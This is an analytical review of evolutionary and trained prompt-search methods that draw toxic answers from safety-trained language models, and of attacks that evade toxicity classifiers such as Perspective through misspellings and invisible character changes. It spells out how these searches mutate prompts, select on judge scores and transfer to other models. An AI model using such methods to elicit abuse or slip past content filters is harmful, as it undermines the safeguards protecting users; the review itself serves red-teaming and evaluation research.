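Toxicity search looks for prompts that lead a language model to reply with insults, threats or slurs, so that developers can find out how easily this happens before they release the model. Researchers can check an attack on a classifier by comparing its output for a reworded review with the review's original label. A language model's answers have no such label, and any harm lies in the text itself, so toxicity search scores the answers.

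### The shared loop

EvoTox, the program that Corbo and colleagues introduced in 2025, and ToxSearch, which Shelar and Desell described that November, both repeat four steps:

1. A prompt generator, itself a language model, writes new versions of one or more existing prompts.
2. The model under test answers each new prompt.
3. A judge scores each answer for toxicity from 0 to 1, and this score becomes the prompt's fitness.
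4. Selection decides which prompts become parents of the next generation.

Both programs score answers with Perspective, a toxicity classifier that Google is shutting down. Its scores estimate how likely readers are to find an answer toxic, so an answer that scores 0.8 is not necessarily twice as toxic as one that scores 0.4.

The first prompts, called seeds, come from published lists of harmful questions such as HarmfulQA. Most ask for help with something illegal or unethical, and a model can refuse or even answer these questions without being rude. The search has to turn such a question into one that draws an abusive answer.

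The fitness is noisy, because a language model picks its words partly at random and can answer the same prompt differently each time. Suppose a prompt gets a mild answer, scoring 0.1, nine times out of ten, and otherwise a nasty one, scoring 0.6. Its average score is 0.15. If a search tests fifty such prompts once each, about five of them will score 0.6, four times their average. Selection will favour those five, although they are no different from the other 45.

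### How EvoTox works

EvoTox uses a (1+λ) strategy with λ = 5, so one parent prompt competes with five children. The prompt generator writes each child by rephrasing the parent to draw a different kind of answer: racist, sexist, homophobic, insulting, or toxic in general. Perspective scores each answer in six categories, such as threats and profanity, and EvoTox uses the highest score as the prompt's fitness. Corbo and colleagues left out crossover because they saw no natural way to recombine two meaningful prompts.

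A run has ten generations and so makes 50 tests. In preliminary experiments, this was enough for the average score to level off.

EvoTox always gives the generator a few worked examples of the rephrasing task. Corbo and colleagues also tried versions that give it more information. The second version adds the parent's toxicity score. The third does the same but halves every score above 0.35, to push the search away from prompts where it might get stuck. A child scoring 0.60 then counts as only 0.30 and can't replace a parent scoring 0.34. It would need 0.68 to do so. The fourth version adds a history of the last five steps.

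### EvoTox against other sources of prompts

Corbo and colleagues tested four models that their developers had trained to avoid harmful answers: Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B, Vicuna 13B and DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. They tested each model on prompts generated by the model itself, by Vicuna, and by a version of Vicuna without safety training. This gave 11 distinct combinations, and they ran every method 100 times on each.

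Corbo and colleagues compared EvoTox with five baselines: random search, which drew questions from the seed list; two published collections of other harmful requests; a set of handwritten jailbreak prompts; and AutoDAN, a genetic algorithm that writes jailbreak prompts. Jailbreak prompts are designed to make a model answer requests it would otherwise refuse. AutoDAN needs the model's token probabilities, so they did not run it on DeepSeek-V3, which they treated as a black box.

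EvoTox beat all the baselines in every combination, with an effect size above 0.9. This is the probability that a randomly chosen EvoTox run scores higher for toxicity than a randomly chosen baseline run, counting ties as half. Handwritten jailbreak prompts sometimes reached a higher peak toxicity score, but they scored much lower on average.

The gap is large partly because the baselines were not designed to search for toxicity. AutoDAN searches for prompts that a model will not refuse, and it achieved the lowest refusal rate. The answers it drew still had low toxicity scores, since a model can explain how to commit a crime in polite language.

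Corbo and colleagues' evaluation of EvoTox does not show how much the evolution contributes, because it lacks a baseline in which the generator rephrases the original seed 50 times with the same instructions and no selection. EvoTox's scores rise from one generation to the next, but the best score from independent attempts would also rise as the number of attempts grew.

### What the prompt generator needs to know

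Showing the generator the parent's score made no significant difference to the average result in any of the 11 combinations. Halving the high scores as well produced one significant gain over the plain version, on DeepSeek-V3 with Vicuna as the generator. Across all 33 comparisons among these three versions, chance alone would produce one or two significant differences.

The extra information may help produce the highest-scoring answers. The top score came from the plain version in one combination, the version with scores in four, and the version with halved scores in six. But this is weak evidence, because each top score comes from a single answer out of several thousand.

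Adding the history made the results significantly worse in 10 of the 11 combinations, usually with a large effect. Corbo and colleagues suspect that the extra text overloads the generator. The one exception supports this, because there DeepSeek-V3, by far the largest generator, wrote prompts for itself. When Vicuna wrote the prompts for DeepSeek-V3, the history again made the results worse.

The choice of prompt generator mattered more than the scores did. Using Vicuna without safety training as the generator drew significantly more toxic answers than having models test themselves, but a larger generator did not reliably help.

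The generator adds little to the running time, most of which goes to waiting for the model under test to answer. That model took a median of about 10 seconds per answer, and Perspective took about 0.1 seconds. Compared with drawing the same number of prompts from a list, EvoTox took 22% longer on Mistral, 27% on Llama 3 and 35% on Vicuna. Corbo and colleagues left DeepSeek-V3 out of this comparison because they reached it over the internet and could not control the delays.

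Corbo and colleagues also counted how often each of the five kinds of rephrasing was selected. If all were equally effective, each would be selected 20% of the time. Racist rephrasings were selected up to 32% of the time and homophobic ones up to 30%, while the generic kind was never selected more than about 15% of the time. They interpret this as showing where the models are weakest. It could also mean that the generator is better at these rephrasings, or that the judge is more sensitive to them.

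### How people rated the prompts and the answers

A developer will care more about a toxic answer if an ordinary user might have written the prompt. Corbo and colleagues therefore asked 81 people, recruited through their own networks, to compare pairs of prompts for fluency. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from −1 to 1, on which "slightly more fluent" counts as 0.5.

The seeds beat EvoTox's prompts by 0.14. EvoTox's prompts beat the handwritten jailbreaks by 0.50 and AutoDAN's by 0.13. All three differences are statistically significant, but the last is small, and the readers agreed with each other only slightly. The perplexity results were similar. Under a language model trained on English novels, EvoTox's prompts were about as predictable as the seeds and much more predictable than either kind of jailbreak.

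Corbo and colleagues drew 30 evolved prompts at random from the final generations and traced each back to its seed. They divided the 60 answers to these prompts and seeds into two surveys. Thirty psychologists and psychotherapists, 15 per survey, rated the answers from 1 (not toxic) to 5 (extremely toxic). Answers to the seeds averaged 1.6 and answers to the evolved prompts averaged 4.5, with moderate agreement among the raters.

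This is the best evidence that EvoTox does more than exploit quirks of its judge. The raters, all Western Europeans, did not see answers to the jailbreak prompts, so the study confirms the improvement over the seeds but not the lead over the other attacks. Their ratings also suggest that an answer can be very toxic even if Perspective gives it a middling score, since the average score in the preliminary experiments had levelled off at about 0.35.

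### How ToxSearch manages a population

ToxSearch keeps many prompts and lets their number grow. Shelar and Desell first tried a population of fixed size, but it quickly settled on one topic and failed to find toxic answers. They now compare each prompt's score with S, the highest score so far:

- elite: score ≥ (1 − α/100) · S
- removed: score ≤ (β/100) · S

ToxSearch sets α = 30 and β = 3. If the best score is 0.40, a prompt needs 0.28 to count as an elite, and prompts that score 0.012 or less are removed. If a new prompt then reaches 0.60, the elite threshold rises to 0.42. Because the number of elites isn't fixed, near-copies of one successful prompt can't take every place, and prompts on other topics remain elites as long as they score close enough to the best.

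The paper's pseudocode has a different rule, in which the elites are the top 30% of prompts by rank. Anyone rebuilding ToxSearch would have to choose between the two rules or follow the published code.

In each generation, ToxSearch picks parents at random in one of three modes:

- **Default:** one elite and one non-elite.
- **Explore:** one elite and two non-elites, if the best score has not improved over the last five generations. This adds variety.
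- **Exploit:** two elites and one non-elite, if a straight line through the last five average scores slopes downwards. This increases the pressure towards toxicity.

ToxSearch then applies ten mutation operators to every parent and two crossover operators to every pair. Two parents give 20 + 2 = 22 attempts to create a new prompt, and three give 30 + 6 = 36. A run of 50 generations therefore makes between 1,100 and 1,800 attempts, although some fail or repeat earlier prompts.

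Three of the mutation operators change a single word, replacing it with a synonym, an antonym, or a word the generator fills in at a masked position. Six others negate the question, paraphrase it, translate it into Hindi and back, change its style, introduce spelling errors, or add a harmful topic. The tenth, informed evolution, comes from EvoTox and gives the generator the ten highest-scoring prompts with their scores. In crossover, sentence pairing joins similar sentences from two parents, and semantic fusion uses the generator to merge two prompts into one. None of these operators has to preserve the meaning of the original question.

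### Why most children score lower than their parents

Shelar and Desell ran ToxSearch ten times from the same 100 seeds, using Llama 3.1 8B as both the generator and the model under test. Shelar (2026), the conference version of the paper, reports these averages for each operator. A child is invalid if the generator refused to write it or if it did not follow the instructions.

| Operator | Became elites | Invalid | Elites among valid new children | Average change in score |
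|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 6.3% | 4.8% | 6.8% | −0.06 |
| Synonym | 5.9% | 12.6% | 7.0% | −0.06 |
| Masked word | 5.6% | 28.0% | 8.3% | −0.06 |
| Negation | 4.5% | 18.4% | 5.7% | −0.07 |
| Back-translation | 4.4% | 20.1% | 5.5% | −0.08 |
| Added topic | 4.1% | 39.3% | 6.7% | −0.06 |
| Spelling errors | 3.0% | 53.6% | 6.4% | −0.07 |
| Paraphrase | 3.0% | 40.2% | 5.1% | −0.07 |
| Change of style | 2.5% | 40.6% | 4.1% | −0.07 |
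| Informed evolution | 8.3% | 44.0% | 15.0% | −0.18 |
| Sentence pairing | 2.0% | 0.0% | 8.7% | −0.06 |
| Semantic fusion | 2.1% | 55.7% | 4.6% | −0.06 |

Every operator lowered the toxicity score on average, so the search made progress only because a few children scored far higher than the rest and selection kept them. Becoming an elite is only a modest success, because the threshold rule requires just 70% of the best score.

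Part of the average drop would probably occur without any edit. Selection favours parents with high scores, some of which were high by chance, so submitting the same prompt again would tend to give a lower score. ToxSearch tests each prompt only once, and Shelar and Desell did not retest unaltered parents as a control, so they cannot separate the effect of an edit from this noise.

*Distributed Quality-Diversity Search for Toxicity in Large Language Models* gives an example in which the scores of two prompts did not predict the score of their combination. Sentence pairing joined two almost identical questions that had scored 0.48 each, and the answer to the combined prompt scored 0.013.

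Shelar and Desell conclude that small word-level edits give the best return and that informed evolution should be used sparingly, but their figures do not clearly support this. Informed evolution produced the largest share of elites even when its many invalid children count as failures. ToxSearch probably discards invalid children before they reach the model under test, in which case the advantage per query is larger still, at 15.0% compared with 8.7% for the next-best operator.

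The −0.18 for informed evolution also looks worse than it is, because it is measured against a much harder standard. Shelar and Desell subtract the parent's score from the child's for the other mutations, but for informed evolution they subtract the highest score among the ten prompts that the generator saw.

Their case for word-level edits rests partly on how often an operator produced a valid prompt that was not an elite. They treat a high rate as a strength in the text but mark a low rate as better in their table. The elite rates are also uncertain because there were only ten runs. Of the 66 pairs of operators, only one, masked words and sentence pairing, differed significantly. The operators differed much more clearly in how often they produced invalid children.

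### Do the prompts work on other models?

To see whether the prompts depend on one model's peculiarities, Shelar and Desell collected 437 different elites from all ten runs and tried each once on six other models. In the table, a response counts as invalid if it matches the pattern of a refusal.

| Model | Average toxicity | Invalid responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (source) | 0.342 | 5.7% |
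| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.240 | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.208 | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.193 | 25.6% |
| Phi-3.5 Mini | 0.189 | 1.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.189 | 0.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.158 | 43.9% |

The averages on the other models are 30% to 54% lower than on the source, though some answers still scored above 0.5. (The paper prints the name Llama 3.2 1B for both 0.158 and 0.193. The assignment here follows its later statement that the 3B model had the lowest average.)

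In Shelar and Desell's transfer results, Qwen and Mistral had the highest averages and Llama 3.2 3B had the lowest. These figures contradict the paper's conclusion that the prompts transferred best within the Llama family. Frequent refusals probably explain much of the two smaller Llama models' resistance, which suggests that safety training mattered more than a shared architecture.

The drop is probably smaller than it looks. The 0.342 appears to come from the scores used to select these prompts as elites. Shelar and Desell kept the highest recorded score for each prompt, and none was below 0.279. The other models' scores come from a single new test with no such selection. If Llama 3.1 8B had answered the same 437 prompts again, its average would probably have fallen too. Retesting it would show how much of the difference is due to the change of model.

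### Dividing the prompts into species

A search that returns fifty versions of one successful prompt reveals only one weakness. The elite threshold in ToxSearch gives prompts on other topics some protection but doesn't guarantee that they survive. *Diversifying Toxicity Search in Large Language Models Through Speciation* (Shelar and Desell, 2026) therefore introduces ToxSearch-S, a version that adds species, which are groups of similar prompts that evolve side by side.

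To decide which prompts belong together, ToxSearch-S compares both the prompts and the answers. For prompts u and v, the distance is

d(u, v) = 0.7 · (1 − cos(e_u, e_v))/2 + 0.3 · ‖s_u − s_v‖/√8.

Here e is the sentence vector of the prompt, and s is the list of eight scores that Perspective gives to the answer. Both parts lie between 0 and 1.

If two prompts have a cosine similarity of 0.6 and their answers differ by 0.1 on each of the eight scores, the distance is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.17. This is below the limit of 0.25, so the prompts can share a species. If the cosine similarity were 0.2, the first term alone would be 0.28, and the prompts could not share a species even if their answers had identical scores.

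The highest-scoring prompt in each species is its leader. A new prompt joins the species with the nearest leader if the distance is below 0.25, and otherwise goes into a reserve. When a group of at least five prompts in the reserve are all close enough to one member of the group, they form a new species. Each species keeps only its 25 highest-scoring prompts. If a species supplies parents for seven generations without improving its best score, ToxSearch-S freezes it and uses its queries elsewhere. It also multiplies a prompt's fitness by 0.85 when the model refuses to answer.

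The answers hardly affect the distance, at least at the start. *Distributed Quality-Diversity Search* reports that for a typical pair of seeds, the first part of the formula is 0.434 and the second is 0.022 before weighting, and about 0.304 and 0.007 after.

The same paper defends the weights with a test on the 100 seeds. When the distance used only the prompts, no group was large enough to become a species, while weights of 0.7 for prompts and 0.3 for answers produced seven species. Most of this effect probably comes from scale rather than from information in the answers. The distances between answers are close to zero, so giving them weight makes nearly all the combined distances smaller, and more pairs fall under the limit. Comparing only the prompts and raising the limit from 0.25 to about 0.36 should have much the same effect.

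### Conflicting results for ToxSearch-S

Speciation did better in the first experiment. Over five runs, the highest score was 0.73 with species and 0.47 without, and the median of the ten best prompts was 0.66 compared with 0.45. The prompts evolved with species also covered more topics. Only the highest scores differed, since in both versions 95% of prompts scored below about 0.3.

The reported size of this gap may be unreliable. The same paper gives the maximum as 1.0 elsewhere, which cannot be right if the peak was 0.73. The version without species also did worse than in the original ToxSearch experiment, where one of the elites scored 0.60. That experiment had ten runs instead of five, and a peak depends on a single lucky answer, so chance may explain part of the difference.

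The longer paper of June 2026 did not reproduce the advantage. It compared ToxSearch, ToxSearch-S and RainbowPlus, a program that keeps its prompts in fixed categories, over seven runs each, with a limit of 1,000 scored answers per run. Their peak scores did not differ significantly, and ToxSearch-S had the lowest median. The paper also added up the best score so far at every point in the run. By that measure, all three programs differed significantly, with RainbowPlus first, ToxSearch second and ToxSearch-S last.

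The paper describes this as lower "search pressure" in ToxSearch-S, which means slower progress for a developer who wants to find toxic answers quickly. The results may differ from those of the first experiment because that experiment gave each version 50 generations, which need not mean the same number of queries. The paper also suggests that 1,000 answers may be too few for the species to mature.

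Whether speciation increased diversity depends on the measure. Among the 50 most toxic prompts from each run, the average distance between sentence vectors was larger in every RainbowPlus run than in any run of the other two programs. But ToxSearch-S produced more clusters, or groups of at least three prompts that lie close together, than RainbowPlus did.

These results are compatible, because fifty prompts on fifty unrelated topics would be far apart on average and form no clusters. A higher cluster count is therefore doubtful evidence of greater variety. More importantly, ToxSearch-S did not differ significantly from plain ToxSearch on either measure, so it remains unproven that speciation improves on the older method at this budget.

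The clearest gain in the June paper is speed. A run on a single process took a median of 12.8 hours. When one process managed the species and separate workers wrote and tested the prompts, the median fell to 7.0 hours with two workers and 4.0 hours with four, without a significant change in the peak score. But runs with four workers ended with a median of 40 species, compared with 19 for a single process. The number of species therefore depends partly on how the work is scheduled, so it is not a reliable count of the model's weaknesses.

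### Fixed categories instead of species

In *Rainbow Teaming* (2024), Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues pursued diversity more directly by deciding in advance what kinds of prompts they wanted. They set up a grid of ten risk categories, such as violence or fraud, and ten attack styles. Each of the 100 cells holds the best prompt found so far for one combination. The method, MAP-Elites, resembles the way Nguyen and colleagues kept the best image for each category.

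In each step, the program takes a random prompt from the grid and chooses a different cell as the target, preferring cells with weak prompts. A language model rewrites the prompt once to fit the target's risk category and once to fit its style. If the result is too similar to its parent, the program discards it. Otherwise, the model under test answers the new prompt, and a judge compares this answer with the answer to the prompt already in the target cell. The program keeps the prompt that drew the more unsafe answer in that cell.

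This judge is another language model, and it only picks the worse of two answers. Samvelyan and colleagues give two reasons for avoiding scores. Language models' judgments match people's more often when the models compare answers than when they grade them one at a time, and a search can push a score to the top of its scale, where it can't show further improvement. The program also swaps the two answers and takes a majority vote to reduce the effect of their order.

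After 2,000 steps, about 92% of the prompts in the grid drew unsafe answers from Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, and 98% from Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. GPT-4 was used to classify the answers. On a sample of 100 cases, its classifications matched people's 81% of the time, close to the 83% agreement between people. The percentages are not comparable with ToxSearch's scores, because an answer can be unsafe without being abusive.

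Samvelyan and colleagues also tested whether the grid helps the search. They compared the full method with one variant that generated every prompt from scratch and another that rewrote prompts only within their own cells. Both variants succeeded less often against Llama 2, so a prompt that works in one category seems to be a useful starting point for another. EvoTox and ToxSearch have no comparable test of what their populations or selection rules contribute.

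A grid ensures that the search covers every listed category, and each cell has a label that developers can understand, but it cannot reveal a kind of failure that nobody thought to list. Species can form around unexpected topics, but someone then has to read the prompts to find out what they have in common. Samvelyan and colleagues also trained a model on the prompts they had found, which made it more resistant to new attacks, including another round of their own method.

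### Training the generator

The search influences the prompt generators in EvoTox, ToxSearch and Rainbow Teaming only through the text they receive as input. *ToxiPrompt* (Lee and Lee, 2026) instead trains the generator and uses no population, mutation or crossover.

Training has two stages. In the first, the generator receives a higher reward for prompts that differ from the others in wording and meaning, whether or not they draw toxic answers. In the second, it also receives a reward for toxic answers, as scored by Perspective. A penalty for moving too far from the first-stage generator keeps it from repeating a few successful prompts, and this penalty gradually decreases during training.

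Lee and Lee ask the model under test for several answers to each prompt and count only the most toxic. This makes rare failures easier to detect. If a prompt draws a toxic answer 10% of the time, five tests will find at least one toxic answer 41% of the time. Counting only the most toxic answer also makes the scores higher than a single test would, so the toxicity of 0.651 that ToxiPrompt achieved on Llama 3.2 1B does not mean that its prompts are better than ToxSearch's.

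To rank methods, Lee and Lee combine toxicity T with a measure of diversity D, which is high when the prompts share few phrases:

HM = 2 / (1/D + 1/T)

This harmonic mean is low if either diversity (D) or toxicity (T) is low. ToxiPrompt scored 0.779 (D = 0.970, T = 0.651), and CALM, the best of four other trained methods, scored 0.680 (D = 0.768, T = 0.610). Most of ToxiPrompt's lead comes from diversity, since it would still have scored 0.749 with CALM's toxicity.

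Three annotators also rated the harmfulness of 20 answers per method, drawn from each method's 30 most harmful. ToxiPrompt's answers averaged 0.850 and CALM's 0.517. Because the samples included only the most harmful answers, these averages are a poor guide to each method's typical answers.

When Lee and Lee tested the generator on Qwen and Mistral models without further training, it also produced more toxic answers than CALM's, by 60% and 71% respectively. A trained generator could therefore save a developer from starting a new search for every model. Lee and Lee did not compare it with EvoTox, ToxSearch or Rainbow Teaming, so it is still unknown whether training finds more toxic answers than evolution for the same number of queries.

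## The toxicity classifier as target and as judge

EvoTox, ToxSearch and ToxiPrompt all use Perspective to determine which answers are toxic. Other researchers had spent years trying to fool the same classifier with attacks that made toxic text score low, whereas a toxicity search looks for answers that score high. An answer can score high because it is toxic or because the classifier scores it wrongly, and the search cannot distinguish the two cases.

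Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, released Perspective in 2017 to help publishers screen readers' comments. The classifier was trained on comments that panels of ten people had rated from "very toxic" to "very healthy". Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave a discussion.

### Attacks on toxicity classifiers

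Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017), in *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, tested the classifier on 24 February 2017, soon after its release. They took nine abusive phrases with toxicity scores between 79% and 91% from its demonstration website. They misspelled or broke up the insults by hand, without using a search algorithm or looking for the most effective misspellings. The scores fell to between 2% and 20%, although the insults were still easy to read. An edit that worked in one phrase tended to work in others, so an attacker could collect such edits once and reuse them.

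The 2017 classifier also made the opposite error. Negating the same nine phrases lowered their toxicity scores only to between 65% and 84%. "It's stupid and wrong" scored 89%, the version with a misspelled insult scored 17%, and "It's not stupid and wrong" scored 83%. The classifier evidently reacted more to particular words than to the sentence's meaning.

A filter can reverse much of the effect that misspellings have on toxicity scores. *Shielding Google's language toxicity model against adversarial attacks* (2018) describes one that restores disguised words before Perspective scores the text. On a test set where nearly every toxic word was disguised, the filter brought average scores back to within 0.03 of the originals in all but four cases.

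*Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021) altered the character codes behind a text in ways a reader would not notice, because the text looks the same, or almost the same, on screen. This largely avoids the validity problem of word replacement, since people still read the original words while the classifier receives different input.

To place the changes, they used differential evolution, a population search that works on lists of numbers. In this attack, the numbers describe where each change goes and what form it takes. For every candidate p, the algorithm draws three others at random, a, b and c, and builds a rival. Each number k in the rival has a fixed chance of being

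aₖ + F · (bₖ − cₖ),

where F is a constant that sets the step size. Otherwise the rival keeps p's number, except that at least one number always comes from the formula. The rival replaces p if its fitness is at least as high.

Suppose one of the numbers is a position in the text, with a at 12, b at 20 and c at 15, and F is 0.8. The rival then tries position 12 + 0.8 × 5 = 16. The differences between candidates are large while the population is spread out and shrink as it converges, so the search moves from large steps to small ones without needing a gradient. (The published pseudocode subtracts b from itself, which must be a misprint, because the rival would then only copy numbers from a.)

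Boucher and colleagues kept 32 candidates for at most 10 rounds. By their description, that takes about 32 + 10 × 32 = 352 queries per text, compared with up to 6,160 for the 2018 genetic attack.

Boucher and colleagues attacked a toxicity classifier published by IBM on 250 toxic Wikipedia comments. They could see its scores and make up to five changes per comment. Three of the four kinds of change lowered the classifier's performance by up to 75%. The fourth had no effect, perhaps because the classifier discards the codes this change relies on before processing the text. The researchers also tested Perspective on 50 sentences, and it made more mistakes as the number of changes rose.

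Hiding the scores gave little protection. On an entailment classifier, the attack produced the target label in up to 80.0% of cases with the scores visible and 79.6% with only the label visible. Random sampling would presumably also have found many of the changes that succeeded in the label-only setting.

One defence converts the text to an image and reads it back with character-recognition software. On a translation model, this stopped three of the four kinds of change completely and most of the fourth, but lowered translation quality on ordinary text by 6.2%.

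*Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor* (2024) introduced ToxicTrap, a set of attacks that succeed only when a classifier labels toxic text as benign. The paper also described training classifiers on examples from several attacks at once to make the classifiers more resistant to attack.

### What a Perspective score means

Jigsaw's documentation, as quoted by a GitHub user, explains that a score of 0.8 for "You are an idiot" means that 8 out of 10 people would call the comment toxic. A widely recognised insult can therefore score higher than a carefully worded threat.

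The scores are also unreliable as probabilities. *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection* (Vidgen, Staton and colleagues, 2020) sampled 1,000 tweets sent to candidates in the 2017 British general election, 50 from each of 20 equal bands of Perspective's scale. If the scores were true probabilities, about 500 of the tweets would have been toxic. Five trained annotators found between 12 and 103. A score of 0.7 corresponded to a probability of only about 0.2.

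Jigsaw had in fact calibrated the scores, which means adjusting them to match observed frequencies. But it used a dataset in which half the texts were toxic, as Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues explain in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (2026). On such a dataset, a score of 0.7 means odds of 7 to 3. If only one text in ten is toxic, the odds before reading it are 1 to 9 instead of even, and the same evidence gives

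(7/3) × (1/9) = 7/27,

which is a probability of 7/34, or about 0.21. The rarity of toxic text could therefore produce a gap like the one that Vidgen and colleagues found, even if the classifier ranks texts well. On their tweets it did rank them well, with a toxic tweet outscoring a non-toxic one about 90% of the time.

For a language model's answers, the error could also go the other way, as the clinicians' ratings of EvoTox's answers suggest.

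### How a search finds the judge's errors

Even an accurate judge can mislead a search when toxic answers are rare. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 10 are toxic, and the judge gives high scores to 90% of the toxic answers and 2% of the harmless ones. The judge is right about 98% of the time, but the high scorers are 9 toxic answers and about 20 harmless ones. The genetic algorithm then creates new prompts from the prompts that produced all 29. If a rewritten prompt tends to produce a similar answer, the search will also find more harmless answers that the judge wrongly scores as toxic.

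*Machine Learning Suites for Online Toxicity Detection* (2018) describes an apology on Twitter that Perspective scored 0.77, possibly because it contained the word "suck". Repeating the comment raised the score to 0.82, and adding an exclamation mark instead raised it to 0.79. A search for higher scores would favor both edits, although neither made the apology more abusive.

Some of Perspective's known errors involve the topics that toxicity searches explore. An early version scored "I am a gay man" as toxic because it named an identity. Later studies reviewed by Hartmann and colleagues found that it flagged African-American English and reclaimed slurs too often, and mistook replies opposing hate for hate. A model that answers a racist question by condemning racism may therefore score too high. Such errors may have made EvoTox more likely to select racist and homophobic rephrasings.

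Perspective's scores also depend on language. *Toxic Bias* (Nogara, Pierri and colleagues, 2023) found that it rates German text as more toxic than text in other languages. A moderator relying on it would act on about four times as many tweets in German as in English translation. A search could therefore raise fitness scores by getting a model to answer in German, even if the answers were no more toxic.

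The judge also misses some toxic text, and a search will discard the prompts that produced it. Hartmann and colleagues cite an abusive Hindi word that scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97. They also report that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of each text, a limit its documentation did not mention. That is roughly 80 to 90 English words, and many language models' answers are longer. Unless the program splits up long answers, the search will favour those that open with abuse and miss those that become abusive later.

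Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023), in *Critical Perspectives*, tested the classifier after a major 2022 update and still found serious weaknesses in several categories of toxic language.

Human ratings can show whether a search has found toxic answers or errors in the judge. EvoTox has such ratings, but Shelar and Desell relied on Perspective for ToxSearch and involved no human subjects.

### Selection on noise

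If Perspective gives an answer the wrong score, scoring the same answer again will not correct the error. The model's answers to a prompt also vary by chance. Scoring several answers to the same prompt can reduce the error from this variation, but ToxSearch scores only one.

Suppose 1,000 prompts are equally good, with a true average score of 0.30, and that single scores vary around this average in a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest of 1,000 such scores is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean:

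3.24 × 0.05 ≈ 0.16.

The winning prompt scored 0.46, but a second test would return 0.30 on average, so the first score is too high by 0.16. This excess would be about 0.11 with 50 prompts and 0.08 with 10. It grows slowly with the number of prompts and in direct proportion to the noise.

When the prompts differ in quality, part of the winner's lead is real. If their true averages also have a standard deviation of 0.05, the observed scores have a standard deviation of √(0.05² + 0.05²) ≈ 0.071. The best of 1,000 then scores about 0.23 above the mean, and half of that lead (0.11) is luck.

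Elitism preserves scores that are high by chance. EvoTox doesn't retest a parent before comparing it with new children, so one unusually toxic answer can keep a prompt ahead of better ones. In ToxSearch, a lucky score also makes it harder for other prompts to become elites, because they need at least 70% of the best score so far. If the best prompt typically scores 0.44 but happens to score 0.60, the elite threshold is 0.42 instead of 0.31.

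Shelar and Desell report no second test of the source model, so part of the drop in their transfer results is likely to be regression to the mean, in which results chosen for being extreme tend to be less extreme when measured again.

A rough calculation shows that this part could be large. Depending on the operator, between 2% and 8% of ToxSearch's children became elites. If all the prompts were equally good and the noise again had a standard deviation of 0.05, the top 5% would score on average

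2.06 × 0.05 ≈ 0.10

above their true value. That is about as much as the average score fell on Qwen 2.5 7B, where it fell least, and a little over half of the largest fall.

The 0.05 is an assumption. Shelar and Desell report a standard deviation of 0.050 among the elites' scores on the source model, but that measures differences between selected prompts, not how much one prompt's score varies. The effect would be larger with more noise and smaller with real differences between prompts. Retesting the source model would settle the question and take only 437 queries.

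Shelar and Desell say they want to characterise the worst-case risk. A single abusive answer is evidence of that risk, even if the prompt rarely produces it, provided that the judge scored it correctly. But researchers need repeated tests to show that one prompt or method works better than another. Averaging four answers per prompt halves the noise but takes four times as many queries. Searching with single scores, then retesting only the best prompts and reporting their new scores, uses fewer queries.

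### The closure of Perspective

According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will shut down after 31 December 2026. Jigsaw attributes the shutdown to advances in AI and lower demand for a standalone toxicity classifier. It stopped taking requests for access or larger quotas in February and offers no help with moving to another tool.

Hartmann and colleagues examined 241 papers that used or studied Perspective, which handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. Sixty-one of the papers used it to evaluate language models, and 29 used it to filter training data. The others measured online discussion, compared classifiers or criticised the tool.

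One of the survey's main criticisms is that Jigsaw retrained the classifier without giving users version numbers or a full record of changes, so researchers could not tell whether two sets of scores came from the same model. After Perspective closes, they will also be unable to rerun it to check old results.

*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect of the updates by using a later version of Perspective to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used collection of text openings for testing language models. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, which reduced the number labelled toxic by 49%. Rescoring the same model outputs from HELM, a large benchmark for language models, also changed the models' ranking.

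Using Perspective to filter training data causes another problem for toxicity search. The filter removes text that Perspective recognises as toxic but leaves in the toxic text it misses. A search that then uses Perspective to test a model trained on the filtered data will have trouble detecting the kinds of toxic language that the filter let through.

### Replacement judges and new comparisons

Several other classifiers could take over as judge, but none is a direct substitute. Hartmann and colleagues review these:

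- **Detoxify** is open source, but it learned from data that Jigsaw released for public competitions. It covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's eighteen, and its documentation warns that it scores profanity as toxic whatever the tone or intent.
- **OpenAI's moderation service** is free and uses thirteen fixed categories. Its default name always points to the latest model, so the judge can again change without notice.
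- **Llama Guard and ShieldGemma** are language models whose weights anyone can download. They take a written policy as part of their input, so the user can define what counts as harmful, but results are comparable only if researchers use the same policy.

In their assessment, no available classifier has both fixed versions and a clear statement of what it measures. For new work, they recommend human labels where possible, or calibrated open-weight classifiers. Researchers who use a language model as a judge should publish its settings and instructions.

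Hartmann and colleagues have also archived Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, collected between May and August 2026. A toxicity search can't use the archive as its judge, because the search produces new answers that the archive doesn't contain. Researchers can still use the archive to compare a replacement's scores with Perspective's on the same texts.

A new judge can change the search even if it ranks every answer in the same order as the old one. The plain version of EvoTox only picks the highest score, so stretching or compressing the scale would make no difference. ToxSearch selects elites by the ratio of their score to the best score. If its best prompt scores 0.40, another that scores 0.30 reaches 75% of the best and becomes an elite. A judge that returned the squares of these scores, 0.16 and 0.09, would put the second prompt at 56% and exclude it. Anyone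 who moves ToxSearch to a new judge therefore needs to reset the elite threshold.

Published scores from different toxicity searches were already hard to compare because EvoTox uses the highest of six category scores, ToxSearch uses the general toxicity score, and ToxiPrompt counts the most toxic of several answers. A new comparison should run all the methods on the same models with the same number of queries and a fixed version of one judge. Researchers who saved the answers from earlier runs can rescore them without querying the models again, but rescoring cannot show which prompts the search would have found with a different judge.

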